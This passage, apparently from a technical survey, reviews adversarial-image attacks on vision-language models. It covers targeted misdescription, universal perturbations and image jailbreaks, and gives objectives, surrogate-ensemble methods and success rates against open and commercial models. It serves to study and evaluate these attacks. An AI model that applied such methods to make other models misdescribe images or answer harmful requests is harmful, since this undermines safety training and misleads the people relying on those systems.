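| ViT-B/16 | 1.7 | 17.8 (SU) | 22.9 | 31.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 1.3 | 10.5 (SU) | 17.5 | 29.8 |
| ViT-L/14, larger input | 1.3 | 10.5 (SASD-WS) | 14.3 | 27.6 |

AnyAttack beats the best baseline on every victim model, with or without auxiliary models, but most of its final lead comes from using them. On ViT-L/14, its lead is 7 points without them and 19 with them. On MS-COCO, the full version led the best baseline by 15.0, 18.4 and 18.5 points on three CLIP models, and Zhang and colleagues credit the auxiliary models with improvements of 6.5, 13.8 and 15.9.

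An average over top-10 lists can also make the attack seem more precise than it was. For the full version on ViT-B/16, a correct caption of the target ranked first for 14.6% of adversarial images, still far above the 0.2% for AttackVLM's image matching in the same test.

The methods ranked differently in the other two tasks. SNLI-VE is a classification test in which a model judges whether a sentence fits a picture, and an attack succeeds if the model treats the adversarial image as it should treat the target. AnyAttack scored 17.5% without auxiliary models and 44.8% with them, compared with 24.8% for SASD-WS.

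In the captioning test, Zhang and colleagues had VLMs caption adversarial images made from MS-COCO targets, then compared the output with human captions of the targets. The table shows CIDEr scores, which give more weight to distinctive words. Good captioning models score well over 100 on ordinary photographs.

| Victim | AttackVLM, image matching | SASD-WS (squared error) | AnyAttack, no auxiliary models | AnyAttack, with auxiliary models |
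|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 3.6 | 9.5 | 5.6 | 13.3 |
| BLIP | 3.4 | 12.4 | 6.1 | 13.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 5.3 |

SASD-WS again beats AnyAttack without its auxiliary models, and on BLIP the full version is barely ahead of SASD-WS. The full version did best on InstructBLIP, with 20.3. All of these scores are low, so although some descriptions clearly matched the target in the published examples, the typical one can't have resembled it much. MiniGPT-4's scores probably understate the attack's success a little, because the model tends to write at length even when asked for one short sentence, and CIDEr penalises that.

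### What the pretraining contributed

The best evidence that the label-free stage helps is an ablation, a test that removes one part of a method to measure its effect. Zhang and colleagues trained some decoders from random weights on MS-COCO alone and compared them with decoders first pretrained on LAION-400M. The decoders without pretraining did significantly worse in the search test. Fine-tuning also helped, so the best results needed both stages.

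This shows that pretraining on a huge collection helps. It doesn't separate the effect of dropping labels from the effect of more data, because nobody pretrained a decoder on an equally large labelled collection, and none of that size and variety was available. Dropping labels probably made the scale possible, and the scale probably made the attack better. *DarkLLM* supports the claim about scale, reporting that targeted success rose on every VLM tested when its own generator's training grew from about 30 million samples to about a billion.

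But scale alone was not enough for good transfer. With CLIP ViT-B/32 as its only surrogate, the pretrained and fine-tuned decoder did best in the search test, where the victims were other CLIP models, but lost to SASD-WS in the two other tasks. This is possibly because the decoder had spent 520,000 steps learning to fool one encoder, and what it learned transferred better to close relatives of that encoder than to other models. The search test also involved a different task, so this explanation is a guess, though it fits the older finding that attacks overfit their surrogate.

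The auxiliary models may have helped partly because they are related to the victim models' image encoders. One is an EVA model, and BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 all use encoders from the EVA family. The other is a transformer trained on ImageNet, and BLIP's encoder started from a transformer of that kind. But this can't fully explain the gain, because the same two models also added 12 points on CLIP ViT-L/14, which is related to neither. Using a variety of surrogates seems to have helped in itself.

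### Whether the comparison with the baselines was fair

AnyAttack's main results come from an attack on three surrogate models, two of them auxiliary. AttackVLM used only CLIP ViT-B/32, and Zhang and colleagues report no baseline with the two auxiliary models added. We therefore can't tell from these results how much of AnyAttack's lead comes from the trained generator and how much from the larger ensemble.

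Comparing the baselines with AnyAttack alone removes that problem. As described above, AnyAttack is then ahead in search but behind SASD-WS in classification and captioning. The comparison is still uneven, because AnyAttack was trained on hundreds of millions of images and tuned on the kind used in the test, while the baselines computed each adversarial image with no training on such data. SASD-WS, however, uses a surrogate specially prepared for attack, and AnyAttack's encoder had no such preparation.

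Image matching could easily have been given the same three surrogates, and it is hard to predict how well it would have done. Extra surrogates don't necessarily help it. In *DarkLLM*, AttackVLM succeeded on GPT-4o 3% of the time with either of two single CLIP encoders and 2% of the time with an ensemble. AnyAttack beats AttackVLM by so much, even without auxiliary models, that better surrogates probably wouldn't have closed the gap, but its lead over SASD-WS is much less secure.

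Zhang and colleagues timed each method on 1,000 adversarial images using one A100, and AnyAttack was by far the fastest and used the least memory. The attacker must first train the generator or download the trained version, which Zhang and colleagues have made public. On their project page, they suggest that defenders could also use it to produce adversarial images with little compute and train more robust models on them.

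### The authors' test on commercial models

To test commercial VLMs, Zhang and colleagues used 100 MS-COCO pictures as targets and sent the adversarial images to Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. They showed the model a text along with each image and asked whether the text was highly relevant, partially relevant or not relevant to the image. They counted either of the first two answers as a success.

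| Attack | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, caption matching | 0% | 0% |
| AttackVLM, image matching | 0% | 2% |
| SU (better version) | 0% | 12% |
| SASD-WS (better version) | 5% | 28% |
| AnyAttack, cosine loss, with auxiliary models | 31% | 38% |

This test is lenient, because the model doesn't have to come up with the target unprompted, and "partially relevant" could cover an image with only a trace of it. The published figures don't show how many of the successes were of that kind. But almost all of AttackVLM's images failed the same test, so AnyAttack's images did convey something of the target to both models.

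AnyAttack's lead on Gemini is far too large to be due to chance. Its lead on GPT-4o mini is 10 points, which could be due to chance with 100 images per attack. Both results are again for the version with auxiliary models, so they measure the whole method rather than the label-free part alone.

Zhang and colleagues also list Claude Sonnet and Microsoft Copilot among the systems to which the attack transfers, but their evidence is a set of selected examples. They uploaded images to the public web pages, typed "Describe this image" and highlighted the parts of the answers that matched the target. The examples show that the attack can work in free description and without any hint, but not how often it does. According to the 2024 version of the paper, the pretrained decoder made the images in its examples. If that means the decoder before any fine-tuning, these images are the only evidence that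 the label-free stage can reach commercial models without the auxiliary models.

### Where labels and captions still come in

The claim that AnyAttack trains without labels is true of its losses, but not necessarily of the models and data used with them. The pretraining loss and both fine-tuning losses contain no class names or captions, and the captions in MS-COCO and Flickr30K are used only to score the results.

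CLIP ViT-B/32, which supplies every embedding in pretraining, learned from human-written captions. When the decoder learns to make a car look like a dog, the likeness is therefore measured in a space shaped by human-written text. The training images come from LAION-400M, which was filtered with CLIP to select pictures that matched their text. The auxiliary models, without which the attack loses to a baseline on SNLI-VE, were trained on ImageNet, whose classes were assigned by humans.

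Zhang and colleagues show that an attacker can train the attack itself without labels, given good surrogate models that other people have already trained with labels. Their results don't prove that the surrogates need labels. An auxiliary model trained only on images might have worked just as well, and so might an image-only encoder in place of CLIP, but they tested neither. For a practical attacker, the method is still nearly as useful as one that needs no labels at any stage, since CLIP and ImageNet models are free to download.

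### Why the finished attack still needs a target

In the 2024 version, Zhang and colleagues use a table of formulas to distinguish AnyAttack from earlier attacks. Attacks with "target image supervision" minimise the distance between f(x + δ) and f(xₜ), where xₜ is the target image. AnyAttack minimises the distance between f(xᵣ + δ) and f(x), where xᵣ is a random unrelated picture. They call AnyAttack unsupervised because the noise imitates the "original image" rather than a different one.

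AnyAttack's formula is the same as AttackVLM's apart from the names. The picture that AnyAttack calls the original is the one whose content the victim should report, which AttackVLM calls the target. The random picture is the one that gets altered. AnyAttack finds δ with a trained network instead of a fresh search, and the training can draw its targets at random from unlabeled images. This is a real gain for training, but afterwards an attacker who wants a photograph of a dog to pass for a boat must still give the decoder a picture of a boat.

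An attacker using AnyAttack chooses the target image but not the VLM's exact words, a distinction that the public descriptions blur. The project page states that the method can make a picture of a dog trick a VLM into "generating any specified output", with "this is violent content" as the example. An attacker could come near that by using a violent picture as the target, and the VLM might then describe violence in its own words. Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, point out that the decoder accepts any target image but has no built-in way to encode a particular phrase. When they gave it an image optimised to make VLMs produce a set phrase, the phrase appeared verbatim in 2 of 6,615 responses. This was a hard test, because such an image looks nothing like the web photographs that the decoder trained on, but it was a fair test of the claim about any output.

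*DarkLLM*, which shares two authors with AnyAttack, lets the attacker describe the desired content in words instead of finding a picture of it. A small language model turns the attacker's instruction, such as "a boat", into an embedding, and a generator turns the embedding into a perturbation. Training the system requires instructions paired with target images, whereas AnyAttack can be trained without descriptions.

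## Attacks with no target, and single perturbations that work on many images

An attacker who only wants a model to get a picture wrong doesn't need a target, but may still need a label. The traditional untargeted attack on a classifier raises the loss on the right answer,

−log p(y | x + δ),

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the true class y. Someone has to supply y. Without a label, the attacker can fall back on the classifier's own answer for the unaltered picture, which works as long as that answer is correct.

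An image encoder such as CLIP's has no list of classes, and an attacker can do without y entirely by lowering

cos( f(x + δ), f(x) ),

the similarity between the altered image's embedding and the embedding it had at the start. The unaltered picture serves as the reference, so any unlabelled photograph will do. At δ = 0 the similarity is exactly 1, its highest possible value, so the gradient there is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The attack therefore has to start from a random perturbation.

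This objective is less direct than the one with a label, because the similarity can fall for reasons that hardly affect the answer, for example if the encoder represents a photograph of a dog as a painting of one. The label loss rises only if the classifier becomes less confident in the right class.

### One perturbation for every picture

A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that works on many different pictures. According to *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced the idea for image classifiers and found that a single pattern could make a classifier misread most pictures. To attack an encoder this way, the attacker looks for one δ that lowers the average of cos( f(x + δ), f(x) ) over a large collection of pictures. AnyAttack's perturbations also work on any photograph, but each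 perturbation has a target.

Universal perturbations are generally weaker than perturbations made for one picture, because they can't exploit its particular weaknesses. They also overfit the surrogate more easily, according to *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2026). However, an attacker can apply the same perturbation to any number of new pictures with no further optimisation. The universal attack in that paper adds a second term to the objective, which pushes each training picture away from its caption, so an untargeted attack of this kind still needs human-written text.

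### X-Transfer and its pool of encoders

*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, ICML 2025) uses the simpler, caption-free objective and focuses on the surrogates. The attack trains a single perturbation, with a budget of 12/255, on ImageNet photographs without using their labels.

The surrogates come from a pool of 16, 32 or 64 openly available CLIP encoders that differ in architecture, size and training data. An ordinary ensemble attack would calculate a gradient on every encoder at every step, which takes a lot of compute. X-Transfer picks only a quarter of the pool at each step (4, 8 or 16 encoders).

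To choose them, Huang and colleagues borrowed a rule for the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem about a gambler who must divide a limited number of plays between slot machines that have paid well and machines that are still largely untried. Each encoder i gets the score

Rᵢ + √( 2 ln n / nᵢ ).

Rᵢ is a running average of the similarity that remained on encoder i each time the attack used it. A high Rᵢ means the perturbation has not yet fooled that encoder. The second term is a bonus for encoders the attack has seldom picked, where nᵢ is the number of times it has picked encoder i and n is the total number of picks. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the attack is selecting two encoders from a pool of four and has made 40 picks so far.

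| Encoder | Average similarity left | Times picked | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 16 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.90 | 12 | 0.78 | 1.68 |
| C | 0.55 | 8 | 0.96 | 1.51 |
| D | 0.35 | 4 | 1.36 | 1.71 |

The attack picks encoder B because the perturbation has barely affected it, and D mainly because there is little recent information about it. It then changes each pixel value of the perturbation by 0.5/255 in the direction that lowers the average similarity on these two encoders, and updates their averages and counts. If the averages stayed the same, the next step would use B and D again, and the step after that would use B and C, because D's bonus shrinks each time D is picked.

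The bonus affects the choice of encoders most in the early steps. One pass through ImageNet in batches of 1,024 takes about 1,250 steps, so with the pool of 16 the attack picks each encoder about 310 times on average. By the end of the pass, the bonus is only about 0.23, and the choice depends mostly on the similarities.

The bandit rule accounts for only a small part of the improvement, most of which came from using many varied encoders. With the pool of 16, average success in classification was 69.2% with the rule and 66.9% when Huang and colleagues picked encoders at random. A single fixed surrogate reached 48.4%, so random picking gave nearly nine-tenths of the improvement. Picking one encoder per step worked about as well as using all 16, and took 0.3 GPU-days instead of 8.0.

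The objective also mattered. When Huang and colleagues used the same pool with the loss from ETU, an earlier universal attack designed specifically for CLIP, the success rate was 48.2%, slightly below ETU's result with one surrogate.

### Success on unseen encoders and VLMs

Huang and colleagues define success as the relative drop in a model's score, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% is a success rate of 75%. The table gives these rates in percent. The first four rows are averages over nine CLIP encoders outside the pool, and the others are for VLMs. The search and captioning tests use MS-COCO.

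| Test | Best earlier attack | One surrogate | Pool of 16 | Pool of 32 | Pool of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, eight datasets | 51.6 | 48.4 | 69.2 | 73.6 | 75.6 |
| Classification, ImageNet only | 40.4 | 31.2 | 56.0 | 62.8 | 63.4 |
| Finding a picture's caption | 43.8 | 42.3 | 63.7 | 70.1 | 71.8 |
| Finding a caption's picture | 35.7 | 34.5 | 58.8 | 65.7 | 65.8 |
| Captioning, OpenFlamingo | 22.9 | 34.1 | 39.6 | 47.1 | 53.3 |
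| Captioning, LLaVA-1.5 | 17.2 | 9.4 | 21.0 | 24.2 | 29.6 |
| Captioning, MiniGPT-4 | 12.1 | 12.3 | 23.2 | 24.6 | 28.6 |
| Captioning, BLIP-2 | 13.0 | 18.9 | 44.8 | 52.9 | 64.1 |

These are big improvements over earlier universal attacks, especially since one pattern produced every result in a column. The VLMs were also tested on questions about pictures. On OK-VQA, one collection of such questions, the pool of 64 gave success rates between 17.6% on MiniGPT-4 and 53.7% on BLIP-2. The clearest failure was against MiniGPT-4 on VizWiz, a collection of questions from blind people, where the pool of 64 had a success rate of only 4.0%, lower than that of an older attack made on image classifiers.

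Adding encoders to the pool helps less as the pool grows. Going from 16 to 32 added 4.4 points in classification, and going from 32 to 64 added 2.0. These gains may not come only from the number of encoders, since the pool of 64 also contains larger encoders and the attack uses more of them per step.

OpenFlamingo and LLaVA-1.5 use the same CLIP encoder at the same resolution, but the perturbation lowered OpenFlamingo's captioning score by 53% and LLaVA's by only 30%. So the connector and language model affect how much a damaged embedding harms the answer, even though the encoder supplies all the visual information. The gap between BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 is even larger. They also share a type of encoder, but they take images of different sizes.

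None of the tested encoders was in any pool, but many were closely related to encoders that were. One victim is a large encoder trained with the CLIPA recipe on the DataComp dataset, and all three pools contain a smaller encoder trained with the same recipe and data. The four VLMs also use CLIP-type encoders. The results are therefore strong evidence of transfer to CLIP-type encoders with new weights, but little evidence about encoders with a different origin.

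### Correcting for one surrogate's bias

A varied pool of surrogates keeps a perturbation from fitting any one of them too closely. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to get a similar benefit from a single surrogate in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*. Their DeBias-Attack is also untargeted, but it makes a separate perturbation for each image, with a budget of 8/255. It pushes the image away from its own caption, so unlike X-Transfer, it needs captions.

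Yu and colleagues began by computing perturbations on images without a subject, namely random noise and the average of all the images in a dataset. When they added these perturbations to real photographs, the surrogate, a CLIP model with a vision transformer, made errors. The perturbations transferred fairly well to a CLIP model with a convolutional encoder, but much less well to ALBEF and TCL, two models that process images and text together. Since the original images had no subject, the perturbations must have exploited the surrogate's own sensitivities. They call this surrogate-specific bias, and argue that the gradients for ordinary photographs also contain some of it.

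The correction estimates the bias and subtracts it. At each step, the attack updates one perturbation on the real picture and another on a nearly empty one, the dataset average plus a little fresh noise. It then places both on the real picture and computes a gradient for each. With g for the first gradient and r for the second, the corrected direction is

g − β · [ max(g·r, 0) / ‖r‖² ] · r, with β = 0.9.

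Suppose there are only two pixel values, with g = (3, 1) and r = (2, 0). Then g·r = 6 and ‖r‖² = 4, so the fraction is 1.5 and the corrected direction is (3 − 0.9 × 1.5 × 2, 1) = (0.3, 1). The original direction g mainly raises the first value, but the surrogate's bias accounts for nearly all of that increase. If g and r point in opposing directions, the attack subtracts nothing. The attack then adds the corrected direction to the final perturbation's own gradient and takes an ordinary sign step.

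DeBias-Attack also replaces one word in the caption, and its main success rates are for the altered picture and caption together. Those rates can't be credited to the picture alone, since changing only the text can also be effective. With ALBEF as the surrogate, a text-only baseline succeeded 29.6% of the time when CLIP had to find a picture's caption, compared with 11.0% for PGD on the picture alone.

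The effect of the image correction is clearer in a test that varied only β, so the word replacement stayed the same. The surrogate was ALBEF, and the table gives success rates in percent.

| Victim | Finding captions, no correction | Finding captions, β = 0.9 | Finding pictures, no correction | Finding pictures, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCL | 93.3 | 91.9 | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| CLIP, vision transformer | 56.9 | 70.1 | 65.9 | 73.3 |
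| CLIP, convolutional | 59.3 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 75.0 |

The correction added between 7 and 13 points on the two CLIP models and lowered the result by about a point on TCL, which resembles ALBEF. This would be expected if the correction removes something that ALBEF shares with similar models. The exact size of the gain is less certain because Yu and colleagues chose β from this same test. When they raised β from 0.9 to 1.0, the attack's success rate on caption retrieval fell from 70.1% to 63.9% on the first CLIP model. Part of the gain at the best β could be luck, but every value they tried beat no correction on both CLIP models. The TCL results are also less reliable, because the main comparison gives a different figure for caption retrieval, 97.7%, in what appears to be the same setting.

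Yu and colleagues then asked VLMs to describe the altered pictures. The models received a fixed instruction rather than the altered caption, so the caption could affect the results only through its use in computing the pictures. Compared with SA-AET, an earlier attack, their attack raised the success rate from 19.9% to 30.8% on Qwen2-VL, from 3.7% to 10.5% on BLIP-2, and by 7 to 15 points on three commercial models. They counted a success when CLIP rated the description as a worse match than the average for unaltered pictures. Some unaltered pictures would also fall below that average, so the gains over SA-AET are more informative than the success rates.

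### What an untargeted success is worth

An attacker who can cause errors, even without controlling which ones, can spoil captions, make an image harder to find in a search, or perhaps get it past an automatic check that relies on recognising its content. A universal perturbation lets the attacker do this to every upload with almost no computation per image.

But the attacker doesn't choose the error, so it may not be a useful one. In one example from Huang and colleagues, LLaVA described an unaltered landscape as "A river with mountains in the background." With the universal perturbation, it answered "A book cover with a picture of a river and a building." The answer is wrong, but it still mentions the river, so an attacker who wanted to hide the river would have failed.

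The errors also tend to concentrate on one label. When Huang and colleagues added X-Transfer's perturbation to images from several datasets, one unseen CLIP encoder classified 99.2% of CIFAR-100 images as rays (the fish) and 87.6% of CIFAR-10 images as ships. For photographs of places, its most frequent answer was "cheese factory", at 30.7%. To a person, many of the perturbations look like buildings with scraps of unreadable text. An attacker with a copy of the encoder could find out in advance which label a particular perturbation tends to produce, but the untargeted objective doesn't let the attacker choose that label.

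A high rate of disruption also doesn't mean that an attacker can often get a chosen answer. In the *VisInject* experiment that used AnyAttack's decoder for a targeted attack, Liu and Lao tried to plant set phrases in the answers. They found that 66.4% of the answers changed but only 0.76% contained anything related to the phrase, so the effect was mostly untargeted disruption.

### Aiming a universal perturbation with words

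To give X-Transfer a target, Huang and colleagues replaced its objective with one that matches pictures to a target phrase, averaged over many pictures and several encoders per step. They tested ten phrases by adding each to a dataset's list of classes. With the pool of 64 encoders, unseen CLIP encoders matched an average of 80.4% of pictures to the phrase across eight datasets, and 57.2% on ImageNet. The attack was less effective in search, where the altered picture ranked about 168th out of 3,900 on average for the phrase, too low for most people to see it.

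VLMs tended to describe the phrase's visual content without reproducing its wording. For "A great white shark flying over a bridge", LLaVA reported a shark flying over a city. For "I am going to destroy all of your belongings", it described a cityscape with luggage and bags. Huang and colleagues measured the overlap in wording with BLEU-4, which gives identical sentences a score of 100. The averages on MS-COCO were low, between 11 and 18, although BLEU-4 heavily penalizes short paraphrases.

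The targeted perturbations also damaged ordinary captions more than the untargeted one did on three of the four VLMs. With the pool of 64, LLaVA lost 45.9% of its captioning score to the targeted versions and 29.6% to the untargeted one. BLIP-2 was the exception, losing 52.2% to the targeted versions and 64.1% to the untargeted one. An attacker who only needs a wrong caption may therefore still do better with a target, possibly because moving an image towards a shark leads to a specific wrong description, while moving it away from a river doesn't determine what the description will be.

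Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, built UnivIntruder, a universal attack that specifies its target in words and needs only one CLIP model as its surrogate. Like DarkLLM, it needs no target image. It also needs no access to the victim's training data, but the attacker has to know the victim's list of classes and have a public set of images labeled with class names. It relies on labels more than any other attack in this section.

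Suppose a training picture shows a dog and the target is "hen". UnivIntruder computes the change in the image's embedding, f(x + δ) − f(x), and the change in the words' embedding, g("hen") − g("dog"), and pushes the first to point in the same direction as the second. It computes the corresponding word change for every other class on the victim's list. Writing D for the image change, Dₜ for the change towards the target and Dⱼ for the change towards another class j, the loss is

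−log [ exp(cos(D, Dₜ)) / ( exp(cos(D, Dₜ)) + Σⱼ exp(cos(D, Dⱼ)) ) ].

Using changes in the embeddings instead of the embeddings themselves helps to remove anything peculiar to the training images. If they all have a slight blue tint, for example, the tint affects both f(x + δ) and f(x) and mostly cancels out in the subtraction. Before each step, the attack also rotates, shifts, resizes and sometimes flips the altered images, and covers three random rectangles in each.

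Xu and colleagues mainly tested UnivIntruder on image classifiers, with a budget of 32/255, twice the usual one. ImageNet classifiers assigned the intended class to 69.7% of images on average. Of the earlier attacks they tested, the best reached 66.9% when its surrogate was a classifier trained on ImageNet, like the victims, but none exceeded 28.2% with CLIP as the surrogate. On CIFAR-10, UnivIntruder's success rate fell from 96.3% to 71.1% when they halved the budget to 16/255.

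Xu and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time. On ResNet classifiers trained on ImageNet, the full attack succeeded 77.6% of the time. Using the embeddings themselves instead of changes in them lowered this to 66.8%, leaving the other classes out of the loss lowered it to 20.4%, and dropping the random transformations lowered it to 2.4%. Without the other classes, the attack only pulls images towards the target's text, much as AttackVLM's caption matching does, and it again transfers poorly. The class names don't have to be exact. Replacing them with paraphrases, such as "jet-powered aircraft" for "airplane", lowered success by at most 5 points.

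Xu and colleagues ran a smaller test on GPT-4o with 100 pictures, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and "hen" as the target. When asked to classify the pictures, GPT-4o named only a hen for 16% of them, and both a hen and the real subject for 38%. For another 24%, it mentioned both but described the hen as an unnatural transparent layer.

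## A controlled study of 40 open models in which image jailbreaks did not transfer

The attacks described so far change what a model reports seeing in a picture. An image jailbreak is meant to make a model answer harmful requests it should refuse. A user types the request and attaches the image, which doesn't have to show anything related to the request, or anything recognisable.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open VLMs and found that image jailbreaks almost never transferred between them. There were good reasons to expect transfer, since adversarial images transfer between classifiers, and text jailbreaks computed on open language models had already worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard.

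### Models built from interchangeable parts

Most of the models came from Prismatic, a suite of VLMs built with the same code from different image encoders, language models and training data. Schaeffer and colleagues used that code to build 18 more from six language models and three encoder setups: CLIP, SigLIP, and SigLIP together with DINOv2, an encoder that learns from images without captions. They also attacked DeepSeek-VL and Qwen-VL, which are not part of the suite.

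Because the parts are interchangeable, two models can share only the encoder or only the language model. Ready-made VLMs such as LLaVA and BLIP-2 differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell by comparing them which shared part helps an image transfer.

The attack adjusts an image to make a set of pre-written answers to harmful requests as likely as possible. Schaeffer and colleagues ran it with three collections of request-answer pairs, ranging in size from 520 to about 60,000, and started from either random noise or a photograph. Each pixel could take any value from 0 to 255, which gave the attack far more freedom than one that can change each value by at most 8 or 16.

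To score the results, they tested each model on requests that they hadn't used in the optimisation. Claude 3 Opus, a commercial language model, rated every answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful, and useful to someone who wants to do harm), and they rescaled the average to run from 0% to 100%. A score of 87.5% means that the average rating was about 4.5, not that 87.5% of the attempts succeeded. They also tried two ready-made classifiers as judges, but when they read the answers themselves they often disagreed with the classifiers, so they dropped them.

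Some of the models gave harmful answers without any attack, so each optimised image had to do better than the picture it started from.

### No transfer from single models or varied ensembles

Schaeffer and colleagues first attacked 30 models one at a time. The attack worked on all of them in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the underlying language model had safety training. They call the resulting images "universal", meaning that each image worked with many different requests, not that one perturbation works on many pictures.

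On all the other models, the same images had little or no effect. Changing the starting image or the collection of requests made no difference, and neither did choosing a victim with the same language model or encoder as the attacked model. The result for shared encoders is the most surprising, because having the victim's encoder is a big advantage in a misdescription attack.

Attacking several models at once didn't help either. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised one image against each of three ensembles of eight VLMs. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its ensemble and none outside it, even when they continued optimising for tens of thousands of steps. Jailbreaking eight models took about as many steps as jailbreaking one and reached the same final loss.

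They suggest that the images may fail to transfer because an image can vary in too many ways. The best-known text jailbreak searches over 20 tokens, which allows roughly 10^100 combinations, while an image 512 pixels square allows roughly 10^2,000,000. With so many options, an image can perhaps exploit the separate quirks of eight models without relying on a weakness they share. If so, adding more models to the ensemble would do little to improve transfer, and restricting the image might help more.

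*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) found the same lack of transfer with a different kind of model. Chameleon converts images into tokens and was trained on images and text together from the start, instead of using a connector to join a separate encoder to a language model. The researchers made one image per request on the 7-billion-parameter version, and the better of their two methods succeeded on 47.5% of requests when they ran the model normally. The same images succeeded on none with the 30-billion version. With LLaVA-1.6 they succeeded on 10.0%, compared with 8.8% without an attack, a difference of one request out of 80.

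The 30-billion-parameter version is a hard test because it refused almost everything to begin with. LLaVA-1.6 was easier to jailbreak, and a text jailbreak made on the small Chameleon raised LLaVA-1.6's rate to 41.3%.

### Partial transfer between near-copies

After finding no transfer between ordinary pairs of models, Schaeffer and colleagues tested four VLMs between which transfer should be easiest, because all four started with the same CLIP encoder, language model and randomly initialized connector. One was trained on LLaVA-1.5's data, and the other three on that data plus one or two more datasets. An image made to attack the first model raised the average score on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model.

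They also tested a single VLM at different points in its training. They made an image on the model after one pass through its training data, then tried it on the same model after 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 passes. The effect shrank as training went on. After three passes, most of it was gone, with a score of about 40% compared with about 30% without an attack.

One extra training stage was enough to stop transfer completely. Many Prismatic models skip the first stage of LLaVA's training, in which only the connector changes. An image made on a one-stage model had no effect on its two-stage counterpart, even though both had started with identical parts. The extra stage means that the two models' connectors already differ when their language models start to change. This suggests that the way a model passes visual information to its language model matters a great deal for transfer. *Understanding Adversarial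 Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) later developed this idea into a mathematical explanation.

In the last experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues used nine of these closely related models. They set one aside as the victim and attacked one, two or all eight of the others as surrogates. Transfer improved as the number of surrogates grew, and with eight the scores came close to the ceiling. Only the two-stage model again resisted, even against the ensemble of eight. For the pairs, they had picked the models closest to the victim, so closer surrogates can't explain the further improvement with eight.

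Few attackers will have eight near-copies of the model they want to attack. The result matters more to a developer who lightly retrains a public VLM, because the retrained model may still be vulnerable to jailbreak images made using other versions of it.

### Why misdescription attacks can still transfer

AttackVLM, AnyAttack, X-Transfer and M-Attack all produced images that transferred to other VLMs to some extent. These results don't contradict the failure of image jailbreaks to transfer, because the two kinds of attack require the victim model to do different things.

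A misdescription attack changes the image embeddings that the connector and language model receive. These components then describe the altered embeddings, as they were trained to do, so the attack relies on an ability that all VLMs share.

An image jailbreak has to make a model comply with harmful requests. No ordinary picture does this reliably, so the attacker has no natural embedding to aim for. Instead, the attacker optimises the image to push one particular connector and language model towards pre-written answers. Another model may encode or respond to that image differently, and nothing in its training would correct for this.

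Earlier studies mostly fit this account. Schaeffer and colleagues list four papers that reported clear transfer between VLMs. Two of them aimed only at wrong descriptions or chosen target outputs, and a third studied both misclassification and jailbreaks. They also list two attacks that aimed for a chosen output without a harmful request and failed to transfer, so the harmfulness of the request is probably not the main obstacle.

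The fourth paper, by Niu and colleagues, dealt only with jailbreaks and is a possible counterexample. It reported that images made on three versions of MiniGPT-4 also jailbroke four other open VLMs. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt this, and their objections are fairly strong. Niu and colleagues counted any answer that didn't open with a stock refusal phrase as a success, so even nonsense could count. They also didn't report how often the models complied without the image. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA the request from one published example without an image, it wrote nearly the same answer.

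The contrast between the two kinds of attack still comes from comparing separate studies, which used different models, surrogates and scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't try a misdescription attack on their 40 models. Trying one would test the contrast much better, especially on pairs of models that share an encoder, where misdescription should transfer well if this account is right.

### UltraBreak and looser targets

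Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they have not ruled out transferable image jailbreaks, and that a different optimisation might have changed their findings. Their attack optimised for fixed answers, so it did not reward other answers with the same meaning.

In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) loosened the target so that answers with a similar meaning also count, and restricted the kind of image the attack can produce. Their attack, UltraBreak, transferred from a single surrogate model to several other open VLMs, but had little or no effect on the strongest commercial models they tested.

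UltraBreak also changes the wording of the request, so some of its success might come from the text. Cui and colleagues tested this by leaving out the image. The table shows the percentage of requests in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, that a judge model counted as fulfilled. The surrogate was Qwen2-VL.

| Victim | No attack | Text alone | Text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9 | 10.4 | 71.9 |
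| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.0 | 0.4 | 35.8 |
| GLM-4.1V | 2.1 | 2.1 | 30.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4 | 91.2 | 92.9 |

The image added almost nothing on LLaVA-1.6, which has the highest success rate, but it made a large difference on the other three models. Two of those three come from the surrogate's developer, which may have helped, but GLM-4.1V doesn't. Kimi-VL, also from a different developer, went from 4.4% with no attack to 30.4% with the full attack.

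The judge was a version of a classifier that Schaeffer and colleagues had rejected as unreliable. But a second scoring system, which rates how specific and convincing an answer is, also gave higher scores for every open model tested with it. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen-VL-Chat's average rose from 0.02 to 0.55 and GLM-4.1V's from 0.02 to 0.19, so the gains are unlikely to come only from a lenient judge.

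The same experiments support the earlier negative result. Cui and colleagues tested UMK, an older attack tied to fixed answers. It succeeded on 70.0% of AdvBench requests on the surrogate but averaged only 5.2% on five other open models, which fulfilled 6.0% with no attack.

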